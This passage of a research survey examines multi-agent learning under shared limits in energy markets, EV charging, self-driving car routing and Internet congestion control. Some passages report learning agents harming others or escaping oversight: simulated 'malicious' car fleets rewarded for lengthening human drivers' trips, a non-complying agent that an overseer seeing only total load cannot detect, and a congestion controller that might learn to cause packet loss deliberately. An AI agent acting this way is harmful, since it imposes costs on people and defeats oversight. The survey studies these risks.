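A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows the effect. Two sellers each want to send one unit over a cable that carries one in total, and a seller that sends u loses ½(1 − u)². The shared cost is the total sent. Each seller cuts back until the loss from sending slightly less equals its charge, so 1 − u₁ = 2λρ₁ and 1 − u₂ = 2λρ₂. Since u₁ + u₂ = 1 and the shares ρ₁ and ρ₂ also sum to 1, adding the equations gives λ = ½. The first seller then sends 1 − ρ₁ and the second sends ρ₁. With equal shares, each sends 0.5. If the first seller's share is 0.9, it sends 0.1 and the second sends 0.9. The cable is full in both cases, but the combined loss rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

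Cao and colleagues proved that, in games with suitably curved payoffs and costs, each choice of positive shares gives exactly one equilibrium. If the limit binds, it still binds when the shares change, but total welfare can differ. Rosen had already studied these normalised equilibria, in which the ratios between the agents' charges are fixed.

To find good shares during training, the method copies all the learners, trains the copies for a few updates and measures the sum of their original rewards. It then adjusts the shares in the direction that raises this sum, discards the copies and continues training the real learners.

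In one test, three simulated buildings controlled their energy devices under a common cap on net electricity use. The agents were allowed to exceed the cap by a total of 28.76 kWh over 719 time steps. With learned shares instead of equal ones, the total comfort score improved from −16,870 to −14,510, while the average excess rose from 28.44 to 28.73 kWh. Giving each building its own price made no difference, because every price responded to the same total and so the prices stayed equal.

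The average excess was just within budget, but it varied so much across the three training runs that at least one must have exceeded the budget by more than 4 kWh. The gain in comfort is also weak evidence about how to divide a loss of comfort, because in the run that the paper examines closely, the two buildings with the largest shares had been cooling too much, so using less electricity made them more comfortable. The results also depended on tuning, and three of the six alternative settings did worse than equal shares.

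The trainer needs every agent's rewards and a copy of every learner, so an overseer that sees only demand cannot use this method. The method also aims to maximize total reward, which may leave one agent with most of the burden.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | During learning | In the result | If one agent ignores the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking, Alatur and colleagues | Expected cost within the limit, if exploration is safe | Expected cost within the limit | No guarantee, because others rely on it to keep its policy fixed |
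| Proximal steps, Jordan and colleagues | Adopted policies only, in expectation | Expected cost, for at least one near-equilibrium policy | No guarantee, because the others may be unable to offset its load |
| Log barrier, Jordan and Kamgarpour | Every step, for actual flows or expected loads | The same | No guarantee, because safe step sizes assume that everyone slows down near the limit |
| Primal-dual, Feng and colleagues | None | Stated for a random draw, but fails for the two generators | No guarantee, because the price affects only agents that respond to it |
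| Learned shares, Cao and colleagues | None | The limit at equilibrium, in suitably curved games only | No guarantee, for the same reason |

Most of these limits apply to totals or averages. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead studies state-wise limits, which apply in each state the agents visit and are closer to what a cable or fuse requires. But a convergence result covers only the end point of learning, and only for agents that adopt the algorithm.

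An agent that ignores the price can benefit from the others' restraint. Suppose the second seller on the one-unit cable sends its full unit whatever the price. With equal shares, the price rises from ½ to 1, and the first seller sends nothing. The cable stays at its limit, so an overseer that sees only the total load could not tell whether both sellers had complied.

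## Electric cars charging from one transformer

Electric cars charging at the same site share a hard limit on power, set by their transformer. Unlike the sellers in the energy market, they usually have no common algorithm for staying within that limit. They often face the same electricity price, which can itself cause an overload.

### One cheap hour for every car

Christensen, Jørgensen and Ma (2025), in *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging*, simulated a year in a Danish neighbourhood where all 126 households own an electric car. Each car charged in the cheapest hours before its next trip, and all faced the same hourly prices. They overloaded the 400 kW transformer for 587 hours, and the load peaked at 1,342 kW. It exceeded 800 kW for more than 95 hours, though the standard cited in the study allows that level only in emergencies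 of less than 30 minutes.

In this simulation, the price of charging in a given hour is the same no matter how many neighbours are charging. Everyone charging in the cheapest hour is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because no driver would save money by switching to another hour. The cars don't need to learn anything to reach it.

Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026), in *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, gave cars a reason to spread out. In their model, N cars share a transformer that can charge K of them at once. The day consists of 15-minute slots, and the price in slot t falls as solar output rises:

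p(t) = 1 − solar output in slot t / maximum solar output

A car's reward for the slot is

r(t) = s(t) × (1 − c(t)) × (1 − p(t))

Here s(t) is 1 if the car tries to charge and 0 if it waits, and c(t) is 1 if more than K cars try and 0 otherwise. A car's reward is therefore 1 for charging at peak sun, 0.3 for charging when solar output is at 30% of its maximum, and 0 in an overloaded slot. The reward does not penalize leaving with too little charge, and the study counts these cases separately.

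Each car knows its own battery level, its departure time and either the actual or the forecast price, but not the other cars' needs or plans. If every car chose its slots once a day, this would be an ordinary congestion game with a potential function, because a slot is worth the same to every car that uses it. But the cars can change their plans after a failed attempt, and the weather changes from day to day. Rate and colleagues therefore rely on simulations and do not prove that the cars settle.

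The simulation has 20 cars with 22 kW chargers. The cars arrive at around 9:00, stay for just under eight hours on average and need about 37 kWh each, which adds up to about 33.6 hours of charging. If the transformer can charge six cars at once, that takes at least 5.6 hours, which fits within a typical stay. But if every car waits for the midday sun, only about five hours remain, enough for 30 hours of charging. Some cars will then leave without enough charge, even though the transformer had spare capacity in the morning.

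### How the cars choose

The greedy baseline ranks the slots by price and picks the cheapest ones. If an attempt fails, it ranks the remaining slots again. It never learns which slots are often crowded, and because prices are the same for every car, the cars tend to move on to the same slots.

Linear Thompson sampling estimates the reward from each slot using the forecast price, the time of day and the week of the year, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Each day the car draws a random value from the plausible range for every slot and picks the slots with the highest draws. A slot the car has rarely tried has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the car to try it again. Because each car draws separately, similar cars are also less likely to all choose the same slots.

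The other three learners use policy gradients, like the eight agents in the earlier benchmark, but with neural networks. A2C trains one network to choose whether to charge and another to predict how much the car will earn over the rest of the day. Choices that turn out better than predicted become more likely. PPO does the same but limits how much each update can change the policy. In this study, moving an action's probability from 50% to above 65% or below 35% in one update brings no further gain in PPO's training objective. SPO replaces that cut-off with a penalty that grows with the square of the change.

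### What the cars learned

Rate and colleagues trained the cars on 3,000 simulated days, tested them on another 1,000 and repeated each experiment five times. They drew the prices from four years of Belgian solar data, which is only 1,461 days, so many test days probably had the same weather as a training day.

When the transformer could charge all 20 cars at once and the cars had access to the actual prices, the greedy rule was optimal and linear Thompson sampling came close. With room for only 20–30% of the cars, the greedy rule earned the least and left the most cars short of charge. The three policy-gradient methods, PPO, A2C and SPO, earned slightly more than linear Thompson sampling at 20–30% capacity and had fewer failed charges up to 50%. At 70% and above, linear Thompson sampling and A2C did best. Using forecasts instead of actual prices reduced the earnings of linear Thompson sampling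 but not those of the policy-gradient methods.

Some failures at the lowest capacity may be unavoidable. A transformer that can charge only four cars at once needs 8.4 hours, longer than the average stay, to provide 33 hours of charging.

Linear Thompson sampling learned a reasonably good policy within a few days. When the transformer had room for 30% of the cars, the policy-gradient methods took about 500 days to overtake it. With room for 70%, they were still improving after 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Real drivers are unlikely to accept such long training, and their habits would change in the meantime.

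In another experiment, ten cars used PPO and ten used linear Thompson sampling. At 70% capacity, the Thompson-sampling cars did better. At 30%, they quickly found a good solution, but their earnings then fell as the PPO cars learned to choose slots around them. Linear Thompson sampling relies on a stationary environment, but the PPO cars kept changing the environment.

The Thompson-sampling cars could adapt faster by forgetting old experience, but Rate and colleagues point out that the cars would need to remember at least a year to learn the seasons, so they would still react slowly. Faster learners had the advantage in the commuter simulations of Michailidis and colleagues, but on this crowded transformer the slower learners eventually did better because they kept adapting.

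### What automatic disconnection hides

In the formal model, no car charges in an overloaded slot. The simulator instead disconnects the excess cars at random and lets the rest charge. This protects the transformer but changes the cars' incentives.

Suppose 12 cars each need one slot, and the transformer can charge six at once. A midday slot gives a reward of 1 and an afternoon slot gives 0.4. Under the formal rule, a seventh car at midday would reduce every midday car's reward to zero, so the only pure equilibrium has six cars in each slot. Under random disconnection, all 12 can try to charge at midday, and each has a 50% chance of success. Each car's expected reward is then 0.5, more than the 0.4 from an afternoon slot, so no car gains by moving. Demand at this equilibrium is twice the transformer's capacity. In the simulator, a disconnected car can also try again later, which makes trying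 at midday even more attractive.

The study measures earnings and failed charges, but not how often demand exceeded capacity or by how much. Its results therefore show how well cars share a transformer when a disconnection system protects it, but not whether they would avoid overloading it without that system. If the system failed in the example with 12 cars, the transformer would have to supply 264 kW instead of 132 kW.

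### An operator that prices overload

*Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) puts one operator in charge of all the charging ports. The operator buys electricity a day ahead and tries to keep consumption close to the purchased amounts without overloading transformers or leaving cars undercharged. A single neural network sets the power at every port, so the cars don't learn or choose anything.

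The "price" of overload in this method is a penalty inside the training program, similar to the Lagrangian penalties in the energy market. Drivers never see or pay it. After each batch of simulated days, the program measures the average overload v, in kWh per day, and adds 2v to a running total. The new price is that total plus 5v.

Suppose the running total starts at 10 and the average overload is 3 kWh per day. The total rises to 16, and the price becomes 16 + 15 = 31. If the next batch has no overload, the price falls back to 16. The program sets a second price in a similar way for leaving cars undercharged.

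To run the network, the operator must know each transformer's current limit and how much power households and other users are drawing from it. The operator also needs each car's maximum charging power, whether the car is still accepting power, how much energy it has received and how long ago it plugged in. The operator does not need departure times or battery levels, although training uses the battery level at departure to measure service.

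Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues compared the method with Round-Robin, a rule that lets cars take turns but ignores transformer limits. They tested both on 100 simulated days, with five training runs for the learned method.

| Site and method | Average overload per day | Days with an overload | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 ports, Round-Robin | 3.59 kWh | 77% | 34.2 kW |
| 600 ports, learned method | 0.0017 kWh | 0.4% | 3.2 kW |
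| One 42 kW transformer, Round-Robin | 1.86 kWh | 49% | 19.3 kW |
| One 42 kW transformer, learned method | 0.0014 kWh | 0.6% | 1.6 kW |

Cars also left with more charge on average at both sites, but on the single transformer, the operator's error in following its purchased amounts was 22% higher than with Round-Robin. Overloads were low only after training. Early in training, the network overloaded the single transformer more than Round-Robin did, so the study recommends doing all training in simulation.

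On the 600-port site, fixed prices that the researchers set by hand worked as well as the self-tuning price. A much simpler safeguard also removed all overload in tests on the single transformer. It calculates the transformer's spare capacity and scales back the ports if their combined power could exceed it. With this safeguard, even Round-Robin caused no overload and delivered only 1.9% less energy.

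But the safeguard requires accurate knowledge of the other load on the transformer. Without the safeguard, the learned method overloaded the transformer on 0.6% of days, and on about 23% when its information about the ports arrived 15 minutes late.

Christensen and colleagues also gave control to an operator, but with a simple scheduling rule. When the operator predicts an overload, it reschedules charging, starting with the cars that have the most spare time before departure, and pays their owners for any extra electricity cost. In simulation, this eliminated all 587 hours of overload for about 6,000 Danish kroner a year in compensation. However, the operator needs to know departure times, and the simulation assumed that household demand was forecast perfectly and that every driver took part.

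### Britain's random delay

British law uses a remedy that requires no information about other cars. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require a charge point to wait for a random time before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. The default delay is up to 10 minutes. Charge points must also be capable of delays of up to 30 minutes and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

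The owner can cancel the delay. It does not apply if another device has already added an equivalent delay, or if the charge point is providing a grid-balancing service that requires a quick response. According to the UK government's *Regulations* guidance for sellers, the rules cover private home and workplace charge points sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022. They exclude public and rapid charge points.

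The official purpose of the delay is "grid stability", which the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) describes as keeping electricity generation and demand in balance. It gives the example of many charge points turning on together after a power cut. BEIS's impact assessment, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), adds that a price drop could have the same effect. It cites the Electric Nation trial, in which drivers who had chosen to delay charging caused a surge at 22:00 that was larger than the normal evening peak but stayed within the substation's limits. The government set the default maximum delay at ten minutes because some people were concerned that delays would inconvenience drivers.

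In December 2025, the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) consultation proposed replacing these regulations with broader ones that also cover electric heating and home batteries. The draft kept a random delay of up to ten minutes "where there is a risk of herding". The government expected the first changes for charge points to take effect in late 2026.

Suppose the price drops at midnight and 100 cars are ready to charge at 7 kW each. Without a delay, demand rises by 700 kW at once. If each charge point waits a random time of up to ten minutes, one car starts charging every six seconds on average, and demand rises by about 70 kW per minute. Power stations and batteries then have time to respond.

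But after ten minutes, all 100 cars are charging, and demand is still 700 kW. If the local transformer has room for only 400 kW, it becomes overloaded after about six minutes. If each car needs 14 kWh, or two hours of charging, the overload lasts most of those two hours. A ten-minute delay is also shorter than one slot in Rate and colleagues' simulation, so it would do little to move cars away from a crowded midday period.

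The random starts would have to be spread over at least 3.5 hours to bring the average load down to 400 kW. Even then, chance would push the load above the limit about half the time during the busiest period. A schedule could avoid these overloads, because the cars need 1,400 kWh in total and the transformer can supply 2,400 kWh over six hours. If each car needed 30 kWh within those six hours, the total would be 3,000 kWh, and any delay or schedule that delivered it would overload the transformer.

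## Self-driving cars choosing routes

A road cannot disconnect excess cars as an electrical transformer can, so extra demand causes delays, including for human drivers who have not changed their behaviour. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) studied this on a small simulated network with 22 drivers and two routes. Up to ten of the drivers switched to self-driving cars, which learned by choosing a route each day and measuring how long the trip took.

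### Two routes and a yield sign

Route 0 is slightly shorter than Route 1, but its drivers must yield where the two routes meet. This rule creates two equilibria. In one, all 22 drivers take Route 0 and nobody has to yield. In the other, which is worse for everyone, they all take Route 1, and nobody switches because a driver alone on Route 0 would have to wait for the others to pass.

Suppose Route 1 always takes 60 seconds, and Route 0 takes 50 seconds plus one second for every car on Route 1. If everyone is on Route 0, each trip takes 50 seconds, and a driver who switches needs 60. If everyone is on Route 1, each trip takes 60 seconds, and a driver who switches needs 71. No driver gains by switching alone in either case.

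If the 22 drivers are interchangeable, this is a congestion game even though the delay on Route 0 depends on traffic on Route 1. The number on Route 1 is always 22 minus the number on Route 0, so the delay on Route 0 is a function of its own load. That delay falls as the load rises, but Rosenthal's potential exists whether delays rise or fall with load, so drivers who switch one at a time must eventually stop switching. In the example, the potential is 1,331 when everyone is on Route 0 and 1,320 when everyone is on Route 1, so its minimum is at the worse equilibrium.

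Real drivers leave at different times, so they aren't interchangeable. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured who delays whom on the same network by removing one car at a time and rerunning the simulation. In one arrangement, a car on Route 1 delayed a car on Route 0 by 9.6 seconds, even though it departed later, and was delayed by only 1.2 seconds in return. In a strict congestion game, two drivers who share a resource add the same delay to each other's trips. This network is therefore not a strict congestion game, and Rosenthal's argument doesn't guarantee that its drivers will settle.

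The network also has no capacity limit, and the studies discussed here measure travel time, not overload. If Route 0 could safely carry only 15 cars, the better equilibrium would overload it every day.

### One learner, four learners, ten learners

A single learning car finds the best route. With four cars learning at once, some methods fail. With ten, only two of the methods that Psarou, Akman and colleagues tested, IPPO and MAPPO, found the solution within 8,000 simulated days (almost 22 years). Both are versions of PPO, the method that some of the charging cars used. In IPPO each car learns separately, while MAPPO pools information during training.

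The difficulty is surprising because the ten cars' choice should be easy. In the follow-up, the simulated humans learned for 200 days, settled on Route 0 and then stopped changing routes. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices and found only one equilibrium, with every car on Route 0. The simplified example explains how twelve humans who don't change routes could remove the worse equilibrium. Even if all ten cars were on Route 1, a car that switched to Route 0 would wait for only nine others and need 59 seconds instead of 60.

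While the cars explore, their choices make it harder for each car to learn that Route 0 is faster. A car learning alone in the example always saves 10 seconds by taking Route 0. If nine other cars choose at random, the saving averages 5.5 seconds and varies from 1 to 10, depending on their choices that day. The average also changes as the other cars learn.

PPO's limit on the size of each update may have helped, much as smaller steps let drivers settle on the two parallel roads. IPPO's success shows that cars can find the solution without sharing information. However, a result from a larger network makes it hard to recommend IPPO in general. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulation framework for such experiments. When 20 of 100 drivers in part of Ingolstadt became selfish self-driving cars, independent Q-learning earned more reward than IPPO.

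### What the cars share in training

MAPPO belongs to a family of methods called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central program can use every car's observations and results. Afterwards, each car chooses a route using only its own observations. The cars are still collaborative learners because their training can draw on shared information.

The methods differ in how they work out which car deserves credit for a good result:

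- VDN gives each car a score for each route and trains the scores so that their sum predicts the reward of the whole group.
- QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the scores. Raising one car's score can never lower the predicted group reward, so each car can simply pick its own highest-scoring route.
- MAPPO trains a central "critic" to predict how well a car will do, given what all the cars observe. If the critic expects a trip of 65 seconds and the car takes 60, the car becomes more likely to choose that route again.

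When two cars choose routes at the same time, neither VDN's sum nor QMIX's combination can fully express how each car's best route depends on the other's. This weakness matters at a yield sign. Suppose the two cars need 100 seconds in total if both take Route 0, 120 if both take Route 1, and 130 if they split up. If each car takes Route 1 on 90% of training days, VDN learns that choosing Route 0 leads to an average total of 127 seconds and choosing Route 1 to 121. Both cars then stay on Route 1, although they would save 20 seconds in total if both switched to Route 0. The real problem is somewhat easier because cars that leave later can see what earlier cars chose.

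Central training was neither necessary nor enough to find the solution with ten cars, since VDN and QMIX both use it and did not find the solution. In the follow-up, the cars had less time to learn, and even MAPPO had little advantage. Selfish cars trained with MAPPO averaged 62.0 seconds, compared with 64.1 and 65.7 for two methods in which each car learned alone. None of the three methods came close to the best solution.

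Sharing helped more when the cars had a common goal. In *RouteRL*'s Cologne example, 40 of 100 drivers became "malicious" cars, which received a shared reward for making human trips longer. VDN did best at this task. The cars reached their destinations faster, and the human drivers took longer. Better coordination can therefore make a fleet more harmful to everyone else. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman et al., 2025) likewise found that centrally coordinated fleets can help or systematically disadvantage human drivers, depending on the fleet's goal.

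Central training also reduces privacy. Psarou, Akman and colleagues warn that it exposes travellers' destinations. If whoever runs the training also records departure times, they could often work out where a passenger lives and works, and when the home is likely to be empty. If rival companies run the cars, they would have to share this information with one another or trust a third party with it.

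### Rewarding cars for the delay they cause

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues gave each car its usual reward for a short trip, minus a penalty for the delay it caused others. To calculate the penalty, the simulator reran the day without that car and compared everyone else's travel times. The penalty resembles a road toll, but it exists only in training and nobody pays any money.

In the simplified example, a car that chooses Route 1 while nine others choose at random loses 5.5 seconds on average. It also delays about 16.5 drivers on Route 0 by one second each. If the reward counts both losses, the routes differ by 22 seconds instead of 5.5, which is much easier to learn from.

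The table shows average travel times in seconds after training, when the same choices always produced the same traffic. UCB and IDQN are independent methods. UCB tries options that look promising or unfamiliar, and IDQN is Q-learning with a neural network.

| Method | Selfish cars | Humans among selfish cars | Social cars | Humans among social cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
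| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Human drivers lost 13 to 19 seconds per trip when the self-driving cars were selfish, even though they still took the route that had been best before the cars arrived. With the social reward, the cars approached the best solution within a few hundred days. Changing the reward therefore mattered much more than choosing between independent and central training.

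The network was a favourable test because each car's best outcome was also the best for everyone. In most cities, these outcomes conflict. On a road network from Saint-Arnoult with 111 drivers, ten of them in learning cars, the social reward reduced total travel time by only 5 seconds out of about 27,500. Six of the ten learning cars had shorter trips, but most of the group's total gain came from one car.

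These cars are also not strictly independent learners, even when each updates its own policy, because their reward depends on other people's travel times, which somebody has to collect.

### Results from larger networks

In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested learning methods on a benchmark with 29 real road networks and realistic demand patterns. Despite long, computationally intensive training, the methods rarely did better than the simulated human drivers. The failure is therefore not limited to the two-route network with the yield sign.

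However, cars can benefit without finding the best solution. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The humans learned for 1,000 days, then 377 of them switched to self-driving cars. Each car had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience, although some of the rewards depended on other drivers' times. For the next 3,000 days, the cars learned while the remaining humans kept their old habits. Both groups then learned together for the last 2,000 days.

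The study tried six rewards and compared travel times at the end with those before the switch. A positive number means shorter trips.

| What the cars try to do | Cars | Humans | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten their own trips | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Collaborative: shorten their own and other cars' trips | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Competitive: shorten their own trips and lengthen human ones | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
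| Social: shorten their own and everyone's trips | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Altruistic: shorten everyone's trips | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious: lengthen human trips | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

Self-driving cars with a selfish reward took over the best routes and pushed some human drivers onto slower ones. The average loss for human drivers was small, but it varied between parts of town, and some of their trips became shorter. Adding a social goal to the reward changed almost nothing, and cars rewarded only for the common good made traffic worse.

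The altruistic cars probably failed because the effects of their own choices were hard to detect in their reward. That reward was the average travel time of drivers who set off within five minutes of them, typically about 200 people. If a car's choice adds a total of 60 seconds to the others' travel time, the average rises by only 0.3 seconds, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of everyone else's choices. Rerunning the day without the car isolates its effect, which may be why the social reward worked better in the two-route experiment.

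The malicious cars chose one long route unusually often. That route had priority at a junction near the destination, the same kind of rule that makes Route 0 slow, so the study suggests that the cars were creating queues on the other roads. In Csömör this lengthened their own trips by over a third, while in the Cologne example the malicious cars gained time. How much time a fleet loses or gains by harming other drivers therefore depends heavily on the road layout.

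### Who gains from social cars

The largest follow-up, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), simulated 1,035 drivers in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, each with four possible routes. The self-driving cars trained for 10,000 days and then drove for 100 days without further learning, while the human drivers never changed their habits.

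With 40% self-driving cars in Ingolstadt, selfish routing shortened the cars' trips by 3.74% and lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.66%. A small charge for delaying others cut the human increase to 1.06% and raised the time saved across all drivers from 0.50% to 0.88%. The self-driving cars' saving rose only from 3.74% to 3.79%, while results varied by about 0.7 percentage points between the three runs. The study reports this as a benefit to the cars, but it is safer to conclude that the small charge did not noticeably reduce their saving. Doubling the charge cut the human increase by only another 0.1 percentage points and reduced the cars' saving by 1.3 points.

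Calculating the charge requires one extra simulation per car per day, or more than four million in Ingolstadt. To save computing time, the researchers also tried charging only 10% of the cars. When they chose these at random, the charged cars gained 3.45% and the selfish ones gained 3.78%. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it suggests that a car owner might do slightly better by turning the social reward off. When they chose the cars whose routes mattered most to total traffic, the charged cars ended up 0.18% slower than before the switch and the selfish ones gained 4.21%, so the owners of the cars that could help others most had the most reason to opt out.

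### Training before the cars reach the road

An obvious objection to these experiments is that no company would let its cars experiment on real commuters for 22 years. A company would train its cars in a simulator and release them once they had learned good routes. Failed methods would then waste computing time but wouldn't delay any commuters. The social reward would require a simulator, because nobody can rerun a real morning with one car missing.

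Psarou, Akman and colleagues reply that simulators don't model human route choice accurately enough. A policy that works among simulated humans may fail among real ones, who will also change their routes in response to the cars. The company would then have to keep training on the road, which could bring back the instability.

The Csömör study offers some evidence on this point because its cars first trained among humans with fixed habits and then met humans who adapted. The selfish cars kept their advantage, and in most cases their predictions kept improving. Malicious cars became more effective at delaying the humans once the humans started to react.

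But the simulated humans followed the same simple model in both phases. Each kept a running estimate of the time on every route, gave the latest trip a weight of 20%, and usually chose a route with a low estimate. The test shows that these cars could cope with humans who started learning again, but not what happens if the model is wrong. That is the more serious part of the objection to simulated training, and answering it would require data on how real drivers respond to self-driving fleets.

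In *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial* (revised for ICML 2026), Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue that city authorities should monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose. They warn that more self-driving cars may make the whole network perform worse. In Ingolstadt, however, self-driving cars that chose routes selfishly shortened the average trip but lengthened human drivers' trips, so a city that tracked only the average would have recorded an improvement.

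## Data senders sharing an Internet link

Computers that send data over the Internet have shared limited capacity for decades without information about one another's goals. Like the sellers in the energy market, they choose how much load to add, not which resource to use. A sender splits its data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they wait in a buffer, and once the buffer is full, the router drops the rest. A sender can usually measure only how many of its own packets were lost and how long the acknowledgements took, not the link's capacity or how many others are using it.

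### Additive increase and multiplicative decrease

The classic rule for choosing a sending rate is additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD). A sender raises its rate by a fixed amount each round while it detects no congestion. When it detects congestion, it multiplies its rate by a fraction, such as one half.

Suppose senders A and B share a link that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbps). Each raises its rate by 5 Mbps per round, and both halve their rates after any round in which the total exceeds 100 Mbps.

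| Round | A | B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 25 | 85 | 110 (overload) | 60 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 42.5 | 55 | 30 |
| 9 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 105 (overload) | 30 |
| 10 | 18.75 | 33.75 | 52.5 | 15 |
| 15 | 43.75 | 58.75 | 102.5 (overload) | 15 |

Each increase leaves the gap unchanged and each decrease halves it, so the senders approach equal shares. If they subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the gap would stay at 60. If they halved but increased by multiplying instead of adding, B would always send seven times as much as A. Chiu and Jain proved in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (1989) that AIMD approaches equal shares fastest among simple linear rules based on a one-bit congestion signal. *Network Utility Maximization Revisited* (2016) recounts how Frank Kelly and colleagues later derived a similar rule from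 congestion prices.

The total never settles, and after the first few rounds it exceeds the limit in one round out of six. The overshoot can be as large as the step times the number of senders, so up to 10 Mbps here and up to 100 Mbps with 20 senders. Chiu and Jain therefore wanted the network to signal congestion at the "knee", where delays start to grow, before the "cliff", where packets are lost. In the example, a signal at 90 Mbps would keep the total from exceeding 100 Mbps.

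Their proof assumes that all senders receive the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call this assumption unrealistic and report that TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, does not converge to equal shares in this way. One reason is that acknowledgements take longer to return over greater distances. If A's acknowledgements return twice as fast as B's, A adds 10 Mbps in the time B adds 5. If both still halve their rates at the same time, A ends up with twice B's share.

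### PCC Vivace

AIMD senders follow a fixed rule. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, designed senders that learn from a private score instead. A sender with rate x, measured in Mbps, calculates

u = x^t − b · x · (change in round-trip time per second) − c · x · L

where L is the share of its packets that were lost. The defaults are t = 0.9, b = 900 and c = 11.35. The first term rewards speed with diminishing returns, and the others penalise growing queues and lost packets. The formula uses the change in delay because a queue keeps growing as long as the rate is above capacity. A sender that slowed down, but not enough, would see a longer delay and could wrongly conclude that slowing down had made things worse.

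Each sender repeats four steps:

1. It sends 5% above its current rate for one round trip and 5% below for another.
2. It divides the difference between the two scores by the difference between the two rates, which gives a slope.
3. It changes its rate by the slope times a step factor. The factor starts at 1 and grows if successive changes go in the same direction.
4. It caps the change, initially at 5% of the current rate.

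When a single sender on a 100 Mbps link with almost no buffer sends at 50 Mbps, its tests give a slope of 0.61, so it speeds up to about 50.6 Mbps. At 100 Mbps, the faster test loses nearly 5% of its packets. The slope is −5.1, so the sender slows down by 5 Mbps, the most the cap allows.

Dong and colleagues prove that senders with the same utility function converge to equal rates. The game belongs to a class called socially concave games, in which suitable low-regret learners reach equilibrium. Intuitively, when the link is overloaded, all senders have the same loss rate, but a faster sender gains less from each extra megabit and loses more packets when the loss rate rises, so it has more reason to slow down than a slower sender does.

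Dong and colleagues also describe the equilibrium as unique, but this depends on how the model treats a link that is exactly full. Suppose two senders use 90 and 10 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link without a buffer. The slower sender scores 7.94. It would score 7.71 at 10.5 Mbps, because some packets would be lost, and 7.59 at 9.5 Mbps. The faster sender cannot gain by changing its rate either, so this unequal split is a Nash equilibrium, like the unequal splits in the energy market.

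Vivace senders would still leave the 90–10 split. The slower sender tests rates of 10.5 and 9.5 but never 10, so it finds a positive slope in its utility and speeds up. The faster sender finds a slope of about −4.6 and slows down. In this simplified case, the senders reach a fair split because of how they test rates. Selfish senders with the same utility but a different learning rule might stay at 90–10.

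The theorem also covers an idealised version whose steps shrink to zero. The working version keeps taking larger steps so that it can react when conditions change.

A fair equilibrium can also be a permanent overload. Without the delay penalty (b = 0), and with t close to 1, n senders that each tolerate a random loss rate of p settle at a loss rate of

L = p(n − 1/p)/(n − 1)

if n is above 1/p. With p = 5% and 100 senders, L is about 4%, so they constantly send 4% more than the link can carry. For Vivace's forerunner, *PCC* (2014) reports that a simpler utility function would push the loss rate towards 50% as the number of senders grew. Vivace's default delay penalty is designed to prevent such queues with up to 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link.

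### When senders have different utilities

Different payoffs removed the potential function in Milchtaich's games, but Vivace senders can still converge. Dong and colleagues prove this for a second utility function based only on loss:

u_i = x_i − c_i · x_i · (1/(1 − L) − 1)

On a link with capacity C, senders reach their intended rates if each sender's penalty c_i is set to C divided by its intended rate. For example, on a 100 Mbps link, penalties of 1.25 and 5 produce rates of 80 and 20 Mbps.

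This result is useful to an operator that controls every sender's software, but it offers little protection if senders choose their own penalties. If the second sender also switches to 1.25, both send 60 Mbps, and the link drops a sixth of all packets. The second sender gets 50 Mbps through instead of 20, so it has a good reason to switch.

*Hercules* (2024) points out that fairness is harder to define when senders need different things. An online game may need little bandwidth but very short delays, while a file transfer can use all the bandwidth it gets.

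### Aurora and its successors

Vivace learns while it sends. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, instead trained a small neural network called Aurora in advance. Its reward was

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of packets sent. Aurora sees three statistics about delays and acknowledgements from each of the last ten intervals, then changes its rate by up to 2.5%.

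Aurora trained alone on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, yet it also worked well alone at up to 128 Mbps. It never shared a link during training, so it had no chance to learn to leave capacity for other senders. Jay and colleagues warned that training it alongside TCP could be worse, because it might learn to cause packet loss on purpose to make TCP senders slow down.

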